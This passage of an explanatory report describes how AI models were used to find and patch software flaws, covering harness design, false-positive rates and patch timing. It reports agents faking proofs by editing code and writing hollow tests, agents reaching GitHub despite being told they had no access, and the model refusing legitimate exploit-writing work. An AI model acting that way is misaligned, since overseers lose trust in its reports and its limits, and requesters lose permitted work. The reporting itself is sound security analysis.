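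The company's product chief, Lee Klarich, gave Axios another reason to think the models had done something new. He said they could build exploit chains, and that in several cases flaws too minor to announce separately combined into a high-severity vulnerability. This would be a better reply to the critic than the number of flaws, because a combination can be new even when each part is familiar. But his claim is hard to match with the advisories. The company labelled only three entries high, and one of those, the login bypass, came partly from an outside researcher, Harsh Jaiswal of Hacktron AI. "Several cases" fits more easily if Klarich meant base scores, or individual flaws instead of CVEs.

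The credit to Jaiswal also shows that the audit is wrong to assume the company credited AI with the whole batch. The company said only that AI found a majority of the flaws. In its advisories for CVE-2026-0257 and CVE-2026-0262, the company thanks its internal research teams and does not mention AI, so the advisories do not show whether a model found either flaw.

Attackers have used at least one of these familiar flaws. By October, Unit 42 (2026), the company's threat research team, had seen ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, use CVE-2026-0257 to get into corporate networks. In one case, the attackers moved from the firewall to the system that managed the victim's virtual servers, where they switched off security controls and stole passwords. These attacks show that the May batch contained more than harmless errors, but not that finding the flaw required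 an advanced model.

### CVE-2026-0300, which attackers found first

The most serious firewall flaw that Palo Alto Networks disclosed in May was not in the batch. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0300 PAN-OS* describes a memory error in a login page that some firewalls use to identify network users. An attacker without a password could send specially made traffic to the page and take full control of the firewall. The flaw had a base score of 9.3. Because attackers were already using it, its threat score was also 9.3, and it was labeled critical.

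The company disclosed the flaw about a week before it announced its AI results. The blog flyingpenguin gives the date as 5 May, while CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in PAN-OS* (2026), a warning from the European Union's cybersecurity service, gives 6 May. The blog argued that the AI scan had missed the flaw that mattered most. It also objected that the company announced a batch of flaws with no known attacks but left this one out.

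The dates support only part of this criticism. According to Unit 42's account, which flyingpenguin cites, the first known attempt to exploit the flaw came on 9 April, two days after the company began testing Mythos Preview. The attackers probably knew about the flaw before the scan began or very soon after, so the scan had almost no chance of finding it first.

The scan could still have found the flaw between 9 April and early May, while attackers were using it. The company has not said when it learned of the attacks, whether the models had examined the login page by then, or whether they reported the flaw. If they reported it only after the company knew about the attacks, the company might have had no reason to count it as an AI finding. If they examined the page and did not report the flaw, flyingpenguin is right that they missed it. The company could help settle the question by running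 Mythos Preview on the old code without telling it where the flaw is.

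## How did partners search their code?

Cloudflare divided each repository into many small search tasks and had dozens of copies of the model work on them at once. It published the fullest account of any partner, based on its search of more than fifty repositories. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco also built harnesses and ran several models in them, but gave less detail about how these worked.

### Why a single coding agent was not enough

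Cloudflare first tried searching for vulnerabilities with AI in 2025, by simply giving a coding agent a repository and asking it to find some. A coding agent is a program in which a language model works through a job in many steps, reading files, running commands and changing code. The agent produced findings, but Cloudflare concluded that it covered too little of the code and that too few of the findings were useful.

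Programmers normally use these agents to add a feature or fix a known bug. The agent reads a lot of code and works on one idea until the task is finished. A security researcher instead picks one narrow question, such as whether a certain form handles commands safely, studies it thoroughly, and then does the same for thousands of others. An agent that works on one hypothesis at a time would have to go through these questions one after another.

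The agent would also run out of room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Everything the agent reads takes up space there. When the window is full, the software around the model replaces older material with a shorter summary, and early findings can be lost. Cloudflare roughly estimated that a single session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker could target before this happens.

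Cloudflare needed hundreds of separate investigations, with results that would last beyond a single session so that later searches could build on them. Letting the agent start helper agents did not meet this need. Cloudflare still found a plain coding agent useful when a researcher already had a lead and wanted a second opinion.

Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the same failure. Tenable, a security firm that also tested the model for Glasswing, found that a coding agent used most of its context window working out how a complex service fitted together, which left little for the search. It is unclear whether Tenable was among the first 50 partners, and it published its account in August, well after Cloudflare's.

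### Cloudflare's discovery harness, stage by stage

Cloudflare already had harnesses for earlier models, and it used Mythos Preview to help adapt them. In the version it described in May, five stages carried out the search:

| Stage | Input | Output | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recon | A whole repository | A description of how the software works, and a first list of search tasks | Gives all later agents the same background |
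| Hunt | One type of attack and a hint about where to look | Suspected flaws, with test code where possible | Searches many narrow areas at once |
| Gapfill | Areas that the hunting agents touched but did not cover thoroughly | New hunt tasks | Returns to neglected code |
| Trace | A confirmed flaw in shared code | A judgement, for each program that uses the code, on whether an attacker can reach the flaw | Shows where the flaw is dangerous |
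| Feedback | Flaws that an attacker can reach | New hunt tasks in the affected programs | Carries the search into those programs |

Other agents tried to disprove each finding, merged duplicates and wrote the final reports.

To see how the stages fit together, suppose the company that makes the invented mail server also has a library (code that several programs share) for unpacking compressed files. The mail server uses it to check attachments, and a backup tool uses it to restore the company's own files. Each compressed file includes a number for the size of its contents, and the library relies on that number without checking it.

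In the recon stage, an agent reads the library's repository from the top down and gives each part to a helper agent. They record how to build the library, where data enters it and where its trust boundaries lie, which are the points where data from someone the company does not trust reaches code that relies on it. The agent also draws up the first list of tasks, including looking for memory errors in the code that reads file sizes.

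A hunting agent takes that task. About fifty of these agents run at once, each with its own task and a handful of helpers. This one finds the missing check, builds a small piece of the library in a temporary folder and runs a test that crashes it. It then sends the finding on with the test attached. It also looks briefly at the code for password-protected files and marks that area as not properly covered.

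Gapfill turns the mark into a new task. Cloudflare added this stage because the model tended to return to types of attack that had already produced findings. After finding several memory errors, it might keep looking for more and never examine how the library handles passwords.

Another agent has confirmed the file-size flaw, but its importance is still unclear because the library receives nothing directly from the internet. The trace stage starts one agent for the mail server and one for the backup tool. Each uses an index of the company's code to check whether outside data can reach the flaw. The backup tool opens only files it made itself, so an attacker cannot reach the flaw that way. The mail server opens attachments from anyone, so the flaw is a real vulnerability there. Cloudflare considered the trace stage the most important.

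Feedback then creates a task in the mail server's own repository. A hunting agent examines how the server handles attachments before and after the library unpacks them, and may find a second place that relies on the same unchecked number, which a search of the library alone would miss.

Because of Mythos Preview's inconsistent refusals of legitimate work, a task that produced no findings was not always a sign of sound code.

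### Why narrow tasks gave better coverage

Cloudflare found that the model searched without focus when told only to find vulnerabilities in a repository. It did better when told to look for one type of attack in one function, and given a description of the nearest trust boundary and a record of earlier searches. The model also gave better answers when Cloudflare asked separately whether the code was faulty and whether an attacker could reach the fault.

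Dividing the work also reduces overlap. A thousand sessions that each cover a different 0.1% of a repository would cover all of it. If they picked their parts at random, they would cover only about 63%, because many would pick the same parts. Real sessions left to choose their own parts would probably do worse, since copies of the same model tend to notice the same obvious flaws.

Anthropic's guide *Using LLMs to secure source code*, published on 27 May, describes security teams that the company had worked with. One team added more agents but soon saw little benefit. Another added both agents and areas to search, and most of its results were duplicates. Anthropic advised teams to have a model divide the system first and then give each part to a separate agent.

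The guide also warns that long checklists lead to fewer new kinds of findings. Cloudflare's narrow instructions are largely consistent with this warning, because they mainly limited where an agent looked and what it looked for, while Anthropic objected to telling it how to look.

Narrow tasks can miss a flaw that depends on several distant parts of a program. Anthropic addressed this with a final pass over the whole system, using the findings from each part. Cloudflare's trace and feedback stages partly serve the same purpose across repositories.

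Cloudflare did not publish a coverage figure for the full harness to compare with its 0.1%, or a test of both methods on the same code. The evidence for narrow tasks therefore comes from what engineers at several companies noticed in practice, and nobody has shown how large the improvement was.

### How the harness had changed by June

Cloudflare published more engineering details on 18 June, about four weeks after Anthropic's progress report. They describe a larger, later system than the one that produced the first month's results. They also don't measure Mythos Preview alone, because Cloudflare designed the harness to work with whichever model was best at the time.

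Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) traces the harness back to a skill, a set of reusable instructions for a model. The skill was about 450 lines long and guided a single session through a complete security review of one repository. One run found only about half the bugs that several runs would find together, and mostly the simpler ones. That figure is for the early skill, not the full harness.

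The skill had other limits too. After about an hour the context window filled up and the model lost track of bugs it had already found. A crash meant starting again, and a session in one repository could not follow a flaw into another. Cloudflare turned each phase of the skill into a separate agent and saved results in a database as they arrived, so a crash would lose only the task in progress. It also kept each agent below 25% of its context window. Within about six weeks of the skill's first run, the harness could cover 128 repositories in languages including Rust, Go, C and Python.

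Some of the stages had changed since May. Recon now had about ten built-in types of attack and could add others for a particular repository. Gapfill used a grid of code areas and attack types, and created tasks for the combinations that agents had barely examined. The trace stage now created the new tasks in affected programs itself. Feedback used failed or shallow searches to improve the instructions for tasks still waiting.

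Hunting agents could also start a new agent when they found something interesting outside their task. These extra agents handled about 9% of all tasks, ranging from almost none to about a fifth depending on the model. If an agent lacked something it needed, such as a particular operating system for a test, it could add a request to a wishlist, and the harness would repeat the task once someone had supplied the missing item. The wishlist had received 25,472 entries, an average of 199 per repository. In a month of runs, the hunting agents never used Semgrep, a conventional program that searches code for suspicious patterns.

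Cloudflare did not claim to know what share of all bugs the harness missed, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real codebase. It could only check whether repeat runs still found new bugs, which they did, and how much of the grid the agents had covered. A full grid means that agents have looked everywhere for every listed type of attack, though they may still have missed some flaws.

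Each time Tenable repeated a run, it found about half as many new flaws as the time before, so it stopped after three passes. If the first pass found 80 flaws, for example, the second would add 40 and the third 20. If the pattern continued indefinitely, the total would approach 160, of which the first pass would have found half and the first three passes seven-eighths. That total includes only flaws that this model and harness can find. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs with the same instructions.

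### How long the scans took and what they cost

For a typical repository of about 30,000 lines, a full run of Cloudflare's June harness took three to four hours and produced about 100 initial findings. The longest run took just over 14 hours. Cloudflare also reported about 14 hours for a typical repository, but that figure covers the whole process from the first search to proposed patches.

Nearly all the computing cost came from the hunt stage. Each extra gapfill pass cost about half as much as the first hunt, so two passes roughly doubled the cost. Cloudflare limited the number of tasks per repository and ran between 50 and 200 workers at a time. It ran the big scans periodically because running one after every code change would have been too slow and expensive.

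Tenable gave its costs in money, which Cloudflare did not. One of Tenable's engineers ran a harness 71 times on 37 repositories in June, for about $41,700. Half the runs cost $47 or less, but a few very large ones raised the average to $588. The most expensive run cost just over $9,000.

Tenable calculated these costs using the prices of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which were 40% of those Anthropic had set for Mythos Preview after the trial. At Mythos Preview's prices, the same work would have cost about $104,000, or $1,470 per run. If Anthropic had divided its $100 million in credits equally among 50 partners, each could have paid for about 1,360 such runs. That would have been plenty for a company with fifty repositories, but perhaps not for one with tens of thousands.

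### Palo Alto Networks: several models and added context

Palo Alto Networks ran more than one model over its code because each found different flaws, which the company attributed to differences in their training. Klarich, its product chief, told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI models were about equally powerful but tended to find different types of vulnerability.

Palo Alto Networks also spent a long time on its harness, which gave the models background on each product, information about real attacks and limits on what they could do. Klarich said the share of false positives varied widely depending on the context the models received. After the first scan, the company started over, using what it had learned about which context helped. Unlike Cloudflare, it did not say how it divided the code or how many agents it ran.

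On 17 April, Palo Alto Networks said that hundreds of its best security engineers were assessing the new models, and that in less than three weeks the models had done as much as a year of penetration testing. It later gave 7 April as the date it started using Mythos Preview, only ten days before this claim, so either its tests began earlier or the comparison includes work with other models. The company also did not explain how it measured a year's testing, so the claim is weak evidence of how fast Mythos Preview was.

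### Cisco's Foundry Security Spec

Cisco published the Foundry Security Spec in May. Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation* presents it as written requirements, without a finished scanner. According to Techzine, Cisco said its own code depended too heavily on its internal systems to be useful elsewhere.

The specification defines eight main roles for agents and about 130 requirements, each with a reason. Some roles resemble Cloudflare's stages. Judging by its name, the Cartographer maps the software, as recon does. The Detector searches it, and the Coverage-Guide checks for parts the search missed. A second document sets out eleven principles. Cisco adopted each one after a failure in its own system.

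Cisco's method differs most from Cloudflare's in how it searches. Agents first check every function against written rules from Project CodeGuard, an earlier Cisco project, while other agents explore more freely. If the exploring agents confirm a flaw the rules missed, Cisco turns it into a new rule so that the next search can look for the same kind of flaw everywhere. Programmers can load the same rules into an AI coding assistant to avoid repeating the mistake in new code. Cloudflare's harness also checks for known types of attack but relies more on the model to decide what to look for in each repository.

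Foundry ends a search once it has covered the minimum share of the software that the user set and further work is finding too little to justify its cost. A user can therefore end a search without claiming to have found every flaw.

On 2 June, Cisco said that it had scanned 1.8 billion lines of code in over 25 programming languages in eight weeks, and that the work would otherwise have taken its researchers eight years. It had tested the Foundry design with six models. Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026) also reports the scan and describes the harness as using several models, so the total cannot be credited to Mythos Preview alone. The eight weeks also extended past the first month and ended eleven days after Anthropic's report.

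Cisco did not say how closely its agents examined each line. At the speed of Cloudflare's June harness, covering 1.8 billion lines would have taken 130 to 180 scans running at once, day and night, for the full eight weeks. A company of Cisco's size could perhaps manage that, but it may have searched much of the code less thoroughly.

If Cisco scanned at a steady pace, it would have covered about 1.45 billion lines by 22 May. Anthropic's total of 10,000 serious vulnerabilities would then be about one in every 145,000 lines, even if no other partner had searched any code. The rate for Mythos Preview alone could be higher, because Cisco may have used other models for much of its scan.

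### The tools Anthropic shared

Partners and Anthropic built and shared skills for the model. On 22 May, Anthropic offered the security teams of other qualifying customers the tools that it and the partners had used. The tools included these skills, a harness that maps code and runs search agents, and a threat model builder. A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they could control and what needs protection. An agent that has one can start with the most exposed code and avoid reporting a "flaw" that only a trusted administrator could use.

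Anthropic recommended drafting the threat model from design documents and past vulnerabilities, then having the AI model interview someone who knows the system well. One team also used past flaws to guide the search directly, asking the model whether each of hundreds of old security fixes was complete and whether the same mistake remained elsewhere. This turned up three exploitable flaws in an hour. Anthropic did not name the team, and its guide draws on customers' experience as well as partners', so this may not be a Glasswing result.

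The guide also explains why agents should work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. One team told a model it had no internet access when it did, and the model downloaded material from the code-hosting site GitHub. Another team's agent replied to a question on GitHub during a scan. Neither did any harm, but instructions alone had not kept the agents within the test. Cisco's Foundry likewise puts its restrictions in the system around the model, because its designers expect the model to attempt something wrong eventually.

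Anthropic also released a public version of the tools, the *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026), with a plan for having repeated automatic scans running by the second week. It follows much the same order as Cloudflare's system. One agent divides the program into areas, and others search them in parallel. Anthropic set it up for memory errors in C and C++, where a crash is a clear sign that the agents have found something. A missing permission check causes no crash, so a company looking for that kind of flaw must first decide what counts as proof and adapt the harness to test for it.

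## How did partners separate real flaws from false alarms?

Cloudflare had a second AI agent try to disprove each finding. It also merged duplicates, required a test that triggered the flaw in unmodified code, and checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw in a running service. Microsoft and Cisco describe similar checks. Few partners have published an error rate, and those rates are hard to compare because a false-positive rate depends on the stage at which it is measured.

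### Two accounts of Cloudflare's false positives

Anthropic reported on 22 May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's own post, published four days earlier, gives no totals or error rate. In it, Cloudflare said that it had deliberately set its harnesses to over-report so that they would miss fewer bugs, and that this produced much more noise.

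According to the post, a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. In Cloudflare's experience with AI models generally, findings hedged with words like "possibly" far outnumber the solid ones, and someone has to dismiss each of them. If that takes half an hour, 400 false positives would occupy an engineer for five weeks.

Both accounts can be true if they describe different stages. Suppose a harness produces 1,000 raw findings, of which 600 are real and 400 are false. A second agent then rejects 380 of the false findings and 20 of the real ones. Engineers receive the remaining 600, of which 20 are false. The false-positive rate is 40% before the check and about 3% after it, though the model and the code are the same.

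Cloudflare's team probably had the later stage in mind. Human testers also follow many false leads, but they drop most of them before writing a report, so the fair comparison is with the findings the harness finally sends to engineers. Anthropic did not say which stage the claim refers to, who the human testers were, or how often they were wrong. It also did not say whether the 2,000 bugs still included some false positives.

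Cloudflare's post partly supports the claim in Anthropic's report. Mythos Preview's findings were less hedged than other models' and had clearer steps for reproducing the problem, so engineers needed less work to decide whether to fix or dismiss them. But only Anthropic's report compares Mythos Preview with people.

### A second agent that tries to disprove the finding

An agent that checks its own findings tends to approve them, so Cloudflare gave each finding to a second agent, with different instructions, whose only job was to try to disprove it. The second agent could not report new flaws. Cloudflare found that having one agent challenge another's findings worked much better than telling a single agent to be careful.

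By June, Cloudflare had added checks before and after this step. First, ordinary code confirms that the files named in the finding exist and that the test and proposed patch are at least valid code. The second agent then tries to disprove the finding. If the agent can't, the finding goes to a separate validation system, which uses a different model from the search.

Cloudflare changes models because two models with different training are less likely to make the same mistake. It calls the second model unbiased, which is an overstatement because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code, and so may share some errors.

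The second agent's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11% over the life of the harness. Cloudflare attributes the drop to the better background information that hunting agents now receive about each repository. But a more lenient second agent would also reject fewer findings, and Cloudflare did not publish a test that rules this out.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the company's harness, MDASH, in which some agents argue that an attacker could reach and exploit a flaw, and others argue that this is impossible. If one model reports a flaw and another fails to refute it, MDASH treats the finding as more credible. It then tries to build an input that triggers the flaw.

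### How an agent can produce a false proof

A proof of concept is stronger evidence than an argument, but it can run successfully without showing that a flaw is real. Suppose the invented mail server shortens long attachment names before they reach the faulty lines. An agent could delete the shortening step to make the server crash, but that crash wouldn't show a flaw in the original server, where the shortening step prevents it.

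Cloudflare's agents did edit code in this way to make their exploits work. They also wrote tests that only confirmed intended behavior, such as that a function for running commands runs them. Other tests showed no vulnerability because they assumed the attacker already had the ability the exploit was meant to gain, such as permission to write to a database.

Cloudflare requires a hunting agent to state who the attacker is and which security boundary the attack crosses before it can file a finding. Cloudflare treats a finding as false unless it includes a working test that runs against the original code. In a typical case, an agent compiles about thirty lines of message-reading code, runs the code with memory checks switched on, and shows that the program is reading from the wrong part of memory.

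Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a sensible exception to the rule about original code. Firefox handles web pages in a sandboxed process, which has few permissions, so that a malicious page cannot easily take over the computer. When Mozilla looks for ways out of this sandbox, it assumes the attacker already controls that process, so the model may rewrite the code running there but not the code outside the sandbox. Both companies in effect let the agent change only what an attacker could change.

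The drawback of requiring a working test is that some real flaws are hard to demonstrate. One of Cloudflare's agents used the wishlist to ask for a machine running FreeBSD, a less common operating system, because it could not complete its proof without one. Cloudflare has a separate category for plausible findings that a person must reproduce.

A strict harness would also discard real vulnerabilities if Mythos Preview refused to write a simple test for them. In one case, the model confirmed several serious memory errors and then declined to write an exploit to demonstrate them. Cloudflare did not publish how many of the findings it rejected were real.

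### Why C and C++ produced more false positives

Cloudflare consistently saw more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages such as C and C++. Programmers using these languages control memory directly and must make sure that data fits in the space they have reserved. Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents most of these mistakes, so a model has fewer chances to report one falsely.

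The suspicion can be wrong. In the mail server, for example, a model sees code that copies a file name into 256 bytes of memory without checking the name's length. This is a flaw only if no other code, perhaps in another file, already limits the length. A large C program can contain thousands of places like this, and the model may not have read the code that makes each one safe.

Memory errors are also among the easiest flaws to test. Mozilla uses AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program reads or writes memory it should not. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code and produced too many false positives for wide use. The results became reliable once agents could write and run tests. A C project may therefore produce many false positives at first but few after testing.

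### Merging reports of the same flaw

When dozens of agents search related code, several may report the same flaw in different words. In the invented company's library for unpacking files, one agent might report that a false file size crashes the library, while another reports that a malicious attachment crashes the mail server. One added check in the library fixes both problems. Cloudflare therefore merges findings by root cause, checking whether a single fix would close them all.

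Identifying duplicate findings was difficult enough that Cloudflare needed dedicated agents for it. Comparing file names or error messages was not enough, and having a model compare every finding with every other would take far too long. Cloudflare's validation system held 13,841 findings in June, which form almost 96 million pairs.

Ordinary code first picks out findings that involve the same files, functions or security boundary, or that share unusual words, and gives an agent this short list to compare. The system also checks whether engineers already have a ticket for the problem. If a later scan finds a flaw again, the system reopens the existing record instead of creating a new one.

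Duplicate reports may describe a real flaw, so they are different from false positives. Cloudflare's harness already merged duplicates in May, so the 2,000 bugs may have been distinct, though Anthropic did not say so.

### Can an attacker reach the flaw in production?

The tracing stage of the search checks whether outside data can reach a flaw through the code. Cloudflare's validation system goes further by checking whether this could happen in the running service. An agent looks through the company's settings, internal documentation, tickets and code history. It also checks that the flaw is still present in the latest version and identifies the team responsible for the code.

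Suppose the mail server has a real flaw in its support for an old email protocol, but the company has switched that protocol off everywhere. Attackers cannot use the flaw today but could if someone switched the protocol back on, so Cloudflare calls such flaws real but latent. It separates them from flaws that attackers could exploit now and from flaws that an agent has assigned to the wrong component.

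The false-positive rate can change considerably depending on whether latent flaws are counted as false positives. Cloudflare groups some latent risks with misdirected findings, which it describes as noise. The reviewers of Anthropic's open-source scan could count a flaw as valid even if attackers could rarely reach it.

Mozilla generally does not build exploits to establish whether an attacker could use a flaw. If AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could exploit them and rates the bug high severity. This makes Mozilla less likely to dismiss a dangerous flaw by mistake and leaves engineers more time for repairs.

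Mozilla's rating rules also produce more high ratings. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox bugs high, or about two-thirds, while only a fifth of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs were high or critical. A web browser and a global network have different weaknesses, so the rating rules may explain only part of the gap.

### Cloudflare's totals up to June

Cloudflare published the number of findings left after each stage in its post of 18 June:

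| Stage | Change | Findings left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw findings from the discovery harness | | 20,799 |
| After validation in the harness | −8,742 | 12,057 |
| After adding findings from another harness | +1,784 | 13,841 |
| After merging duplicates | −5,442 | 8,399 |
| After removing misdirected and low-risk findings | −1,154 | 7,245 |

The 7,245 findings left at the end went to engineering teams. Most of the other 65% of the raw findings were removed for reasons other than being false positives. The largest identifiable group was the 5,442 duplicates. The 1,154 findings removed in the last step included real flaws in the wrong repository, and Cloudflare sent some of these back through the system.

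The 8,742 findings that dropped out during validation were not all false, since they include duplicates from within the harness and findings that a person still had to reproduce. If the 11% rejection rate applies to all 20,799 raw findings, the second agent rejected about 2,300, and the other 6,400 or so dropped out for different reasons. The number of rejections was higher if the 11% describes only recent scans.

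These totals cannot be compared with the 2,000 bugs in Anthropic's report. They cover the whole life of the harness up to June, several models and 145 repositories, and they include findings from another harness. The 2,000 bugs came from Cloudflare's work with Mythos Preview up to 22 May, by which time it had reported searching just over fifty repositories. It is also unclear which row of the table those bugs belong in. So subtracting 2,000 from 7,245 does not show how many flaws Cloudflare found in the following month.

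The June figures are also not enough to show how Cloudflare compares with human testers. That comparison would require knowing how many of the 7,245 findings engineers later judged to be false. Cloudflare says it aims to keep the number of unconfirmed findings that reach people as close to zero as possible, but it did not publish that number.

### How long the checks take

Cloudflare starts with about 100 findings from a typical repository. Merging duplicates and checking whether attackers can reach the flaws takes up to three hours and leaves about 80 distinct bugs. On average, about ten of those are serious or exploitable enough for Cloudflare to prioritize.

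Three hours for 100 findings averages less than two minutes each, though agents handle many at the same time. A person who spent half an hour on each would need more than a week of full-time work. The three hours exclude the time engineers spend reviewing the results.

The drop from 100 findings to 80 is 20%, much smaller than the 65% reduction across all of Cloudflare's repositories. Cloudflare says this is because the example covers one pass over one repository, while repeated scans of many repositories produce far more duplicates. The starting points may also differ, since Cloudflare describes the 100 both as raw findings and as the result of an initial validation. The second agent may therefore have already rejected some findings before the three hours began.

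### Error rates at other companies

Palo Alto Networks is the only other partner with a published false-positive rate from a large search of its own products, an average of roughly 30%, according to Axios. If the 75 flaws it announced were what remained after removing false positives at that rate, the models would have reported about 107 flaws, of which about 32 were false. The 30% covers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios does not say whether the company measured it before or after its own automatic checks.

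Palo Alto Networks also said the models produced working exploits more than 70% of the time in internal tests. A model can fail to exploit a real flaw, so the remaining attempts did not necessarily involve false positives.

The available rates measure different things:

| Company | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 11% rejected | Findings that a second AI agent rejected |
| Palo Alto Networks | About 30% false | Findings from several models, at an unspecified stage |
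| Microsoft | No false positives | One test on a driver with 21 planted flaws |
| Anthropic | 9.4% false | Serious open-source findings that people had checked |

Microsoft ran the MDASH harness on a driver, a small program that lets an operating system control a device. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers during training. The harness found all 21 planted flaws and reported nothing else, but 21 findings are too few to establish a false-alarm rate of zero. If 13% of a harness's findings were normally false, it would still have about a 5% chance of producing 21 correct ones in a row. Planted flaws may also be clearer than those in ordinary code.

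Microsoft also tested MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. It found 96% of 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other. These tests measure how many known flaws MDASH missed, not how many false positives it produced. Microsoft did not attribute any of these results to Mythos Preview.

Microsoft uses automation in its regular security updates to judge more quickly how severe a finding is and whether someone can reproduce it. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* says that findings now tend to be better and easier to act on when they reach engineers, but it gives no times or error rates. It also says that human developers and researchers still play a central part.

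Amazon Web Services reports a similar impression but gives no figures. It used Mythos Preview on important code that AI tools were already reviewing continuously, and found that the model needed less guidance from engineers than earlier models to produce useful results. Cisco warns that simply giving a model a repository can lead to invented findings and many false positives. Under its Foundry specification, separate agents handle triage and validation, the system records how each finding passed through them, and a person makes the final decision.

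Cloudflare still relied on people to check findings in September, when it began offering a version of its harness to selected customers. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that the service uses OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Cyber for both search and validation. Data about a website's traffic can raise a finding's priority, but evidence that the flaw exists must come from the source code. Cloudflare's staff check the results before a customer sees them and hold back any that remain ambiguous.

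## How quickly did partners disclose and patch what they found?

Only Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks published enough to give some idea of their speed. Cloudflare's benchmark is about five days for its most urgent flaws and 15 to 20 days for the rest. By 13 May, 36 days after it began testing Mythos Preview, Palo Alto Networks had patches available for every product its customers run themselves. Microsoft and Oracle released far more patches later in the year but did not say how long they took to patch each flaw. Anthropic's May report gave no total for the partners' patches.

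### Is patching now the limit?

In May, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. To test this claim for a partner, an outsider would need to know how many confirmed vulnerabilities were still unpatched, and whether that number was growing.

The number of patches alone doesn't show how quickly partners fixed the flaws they found. Suppose a company that used to find and fix 10 flaws a week starts finding 200 and fixing 50. It now releases five times as many patches as before, but its backlog grows by 150 flaws a week.

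Anthropic also wrote that patched software was rolling out "much more quickly". Its only example about speed was Oracle, which it said was finding and fixing flaws "multiple times faster than before", but it gave no figures. Its examples from Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft were about the number of patches.

Anthropic's best evidence for a backlog came from its separate open-source scan, where maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Partners control their own code, so their record could be much better. But even if Cloudflare had fixed all 400 of its serious bugs and Palo Alto Networks all 75 of its announced flaws, outsiders would still not know what had happened to the other 9,500 or so flaws that partners found.

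### Written, released and installed

"Patched" can mean that a company's programmers have written a fix, that customers can download it, or that it is running on the machines an attacker might target.

In the invented mail server example, the model found the flaw on 20 April and the company released the patch on 12 May. The programmers might have written the missing length check by 22 April and spent the next 20 days testing it and waiting for the monthly release date. A customer that updates its servers once a quarter might install the patch on 1 July. The company could truthfully say it fixed the flaw in two days or in 22, but this customer remained exposed for 72 days after the model found it.

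The last 50 of those days are the most dangerous, because attackers can then study the patch to find the flaw. Releasing a patch protects customers who install it quickly but increases the risk for those who don't.

Companies also choose how much to disclose with a patch. Oracle's policy, set out in its *Critical Patch Updates, Critical Security Patch Updates, Security Alerts and Bulletins*, is to give all customers the same information at the same time. It doesn't publish proof-of-concept code or add technical details later. Withholding this information makes an attacker's work a little harder, but attackers can still use the patch to find where the flaw was.

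### Cloudflare: hours to write a fix, days to deploy it

Cloudflare runs its own network, so it can install its own patches. In its June benchmark for a typical repository, an agent called the Fixer averages five minutes on each of the roughly 80 distinct bugs, or less than seven hours in all. Every fix is ready for an engineer to review about 14 hours after the search begins.

Cloudflare deploys fixes for the ten or so most urgent bugs to its live systems in five days. It releases the other 70 fixes over 15 to 20 days, or about four a day, because releasing 80 changes at once could break something. Releasing them gradually also makes it easier to tell which change caused a problem.

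If the five days include the search, Cloudflare spends nearly 90% of that time reviewing, testing and deploying fixes that already exist. Cloudflare said its bottleneck had moved from finding bugs to reviewing and landing fixes, which supports Anthropic's claim for at least one partner. It also called the Fixer the newest and slowest part of its system.

The Fixer takes the draft patch and test that came with the finding and rewrites them in the repository's style. It then checks that the test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. It normally runs only the test for that flaw, so a pass shows that the flaw is gone but shows little about the rest of the program. A person must review every fix before it is merged.

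These times come from a June benchmark. Cloudflare did not publish how long it took to fix the 2,000 bugs in Anthropic's report. In May it said only that it had fixed every vulnerability from its Mythos Preview work "where action was needed". Taken literally, Cloudflare had no backlog, but it did not say how many of the bugs needed action.

The June post is less clear. It says security staff were still working through the reports and applying fixes, but also that the findings do not represent unpatched vulnerabilities in the live network. Both statements can be true only if the remaining bugs posed no current danger there, for example because they were in features Cloudflare had switched off.

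### The argument against two-hour deadlines

Cloudflare spoke with more than one security team that now aims to deploy a patch within two hours of a CVE's release. The teams want to move faster because attackers can use AI to turn a published flaw into a working attack sooner.

Cloudflare argued in May that this target is a mistake. Before deploying a patch, a company runs regression tests to check that the software still does everything it did before. If these take a day, the company can meet a two-hour deadline only by skipping them, and the new bugs it lets through are often worse than the original flaw. When Cloudflare let a model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else that depended on the code.

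Cloudflare recommended designing systems so that a late patch does less harm. For the mail server, a filter in front of it could reject any email with an overlong attachment name, which would block the attack even before the patch was installed. Running the attachment code separately from the stored mail would limit what an attacker could reach if the filter failed. Cloudflare also wanted companies to be able to deploy a fix everywhere at once when necessary, although it releases its own routine fixes gradually.

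Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells this kind of protection, as it said in the post. But the point about testing does not depend on its products, and Microsoft similarly advised customers to divide their networks so that an intruder can do less damage.

The argument is weaker when attackers are already using a flaw. Each day of testing then leaves systems exposed, and a company may reasonably prefer a patch that might break something to waiting. A filter helps only if someone knows what to block and the attack has to pass through it.

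Cloudflare's five days and the two-hour target start at different points. The two hours begin when a flaw becomes public. The five days are for flaws that Cloudflare found in its own code. Attackers may not know about these flaws, so Cloudflare has more time to test the fix.

### Palo Alto Networks: patches for every product, not every customer

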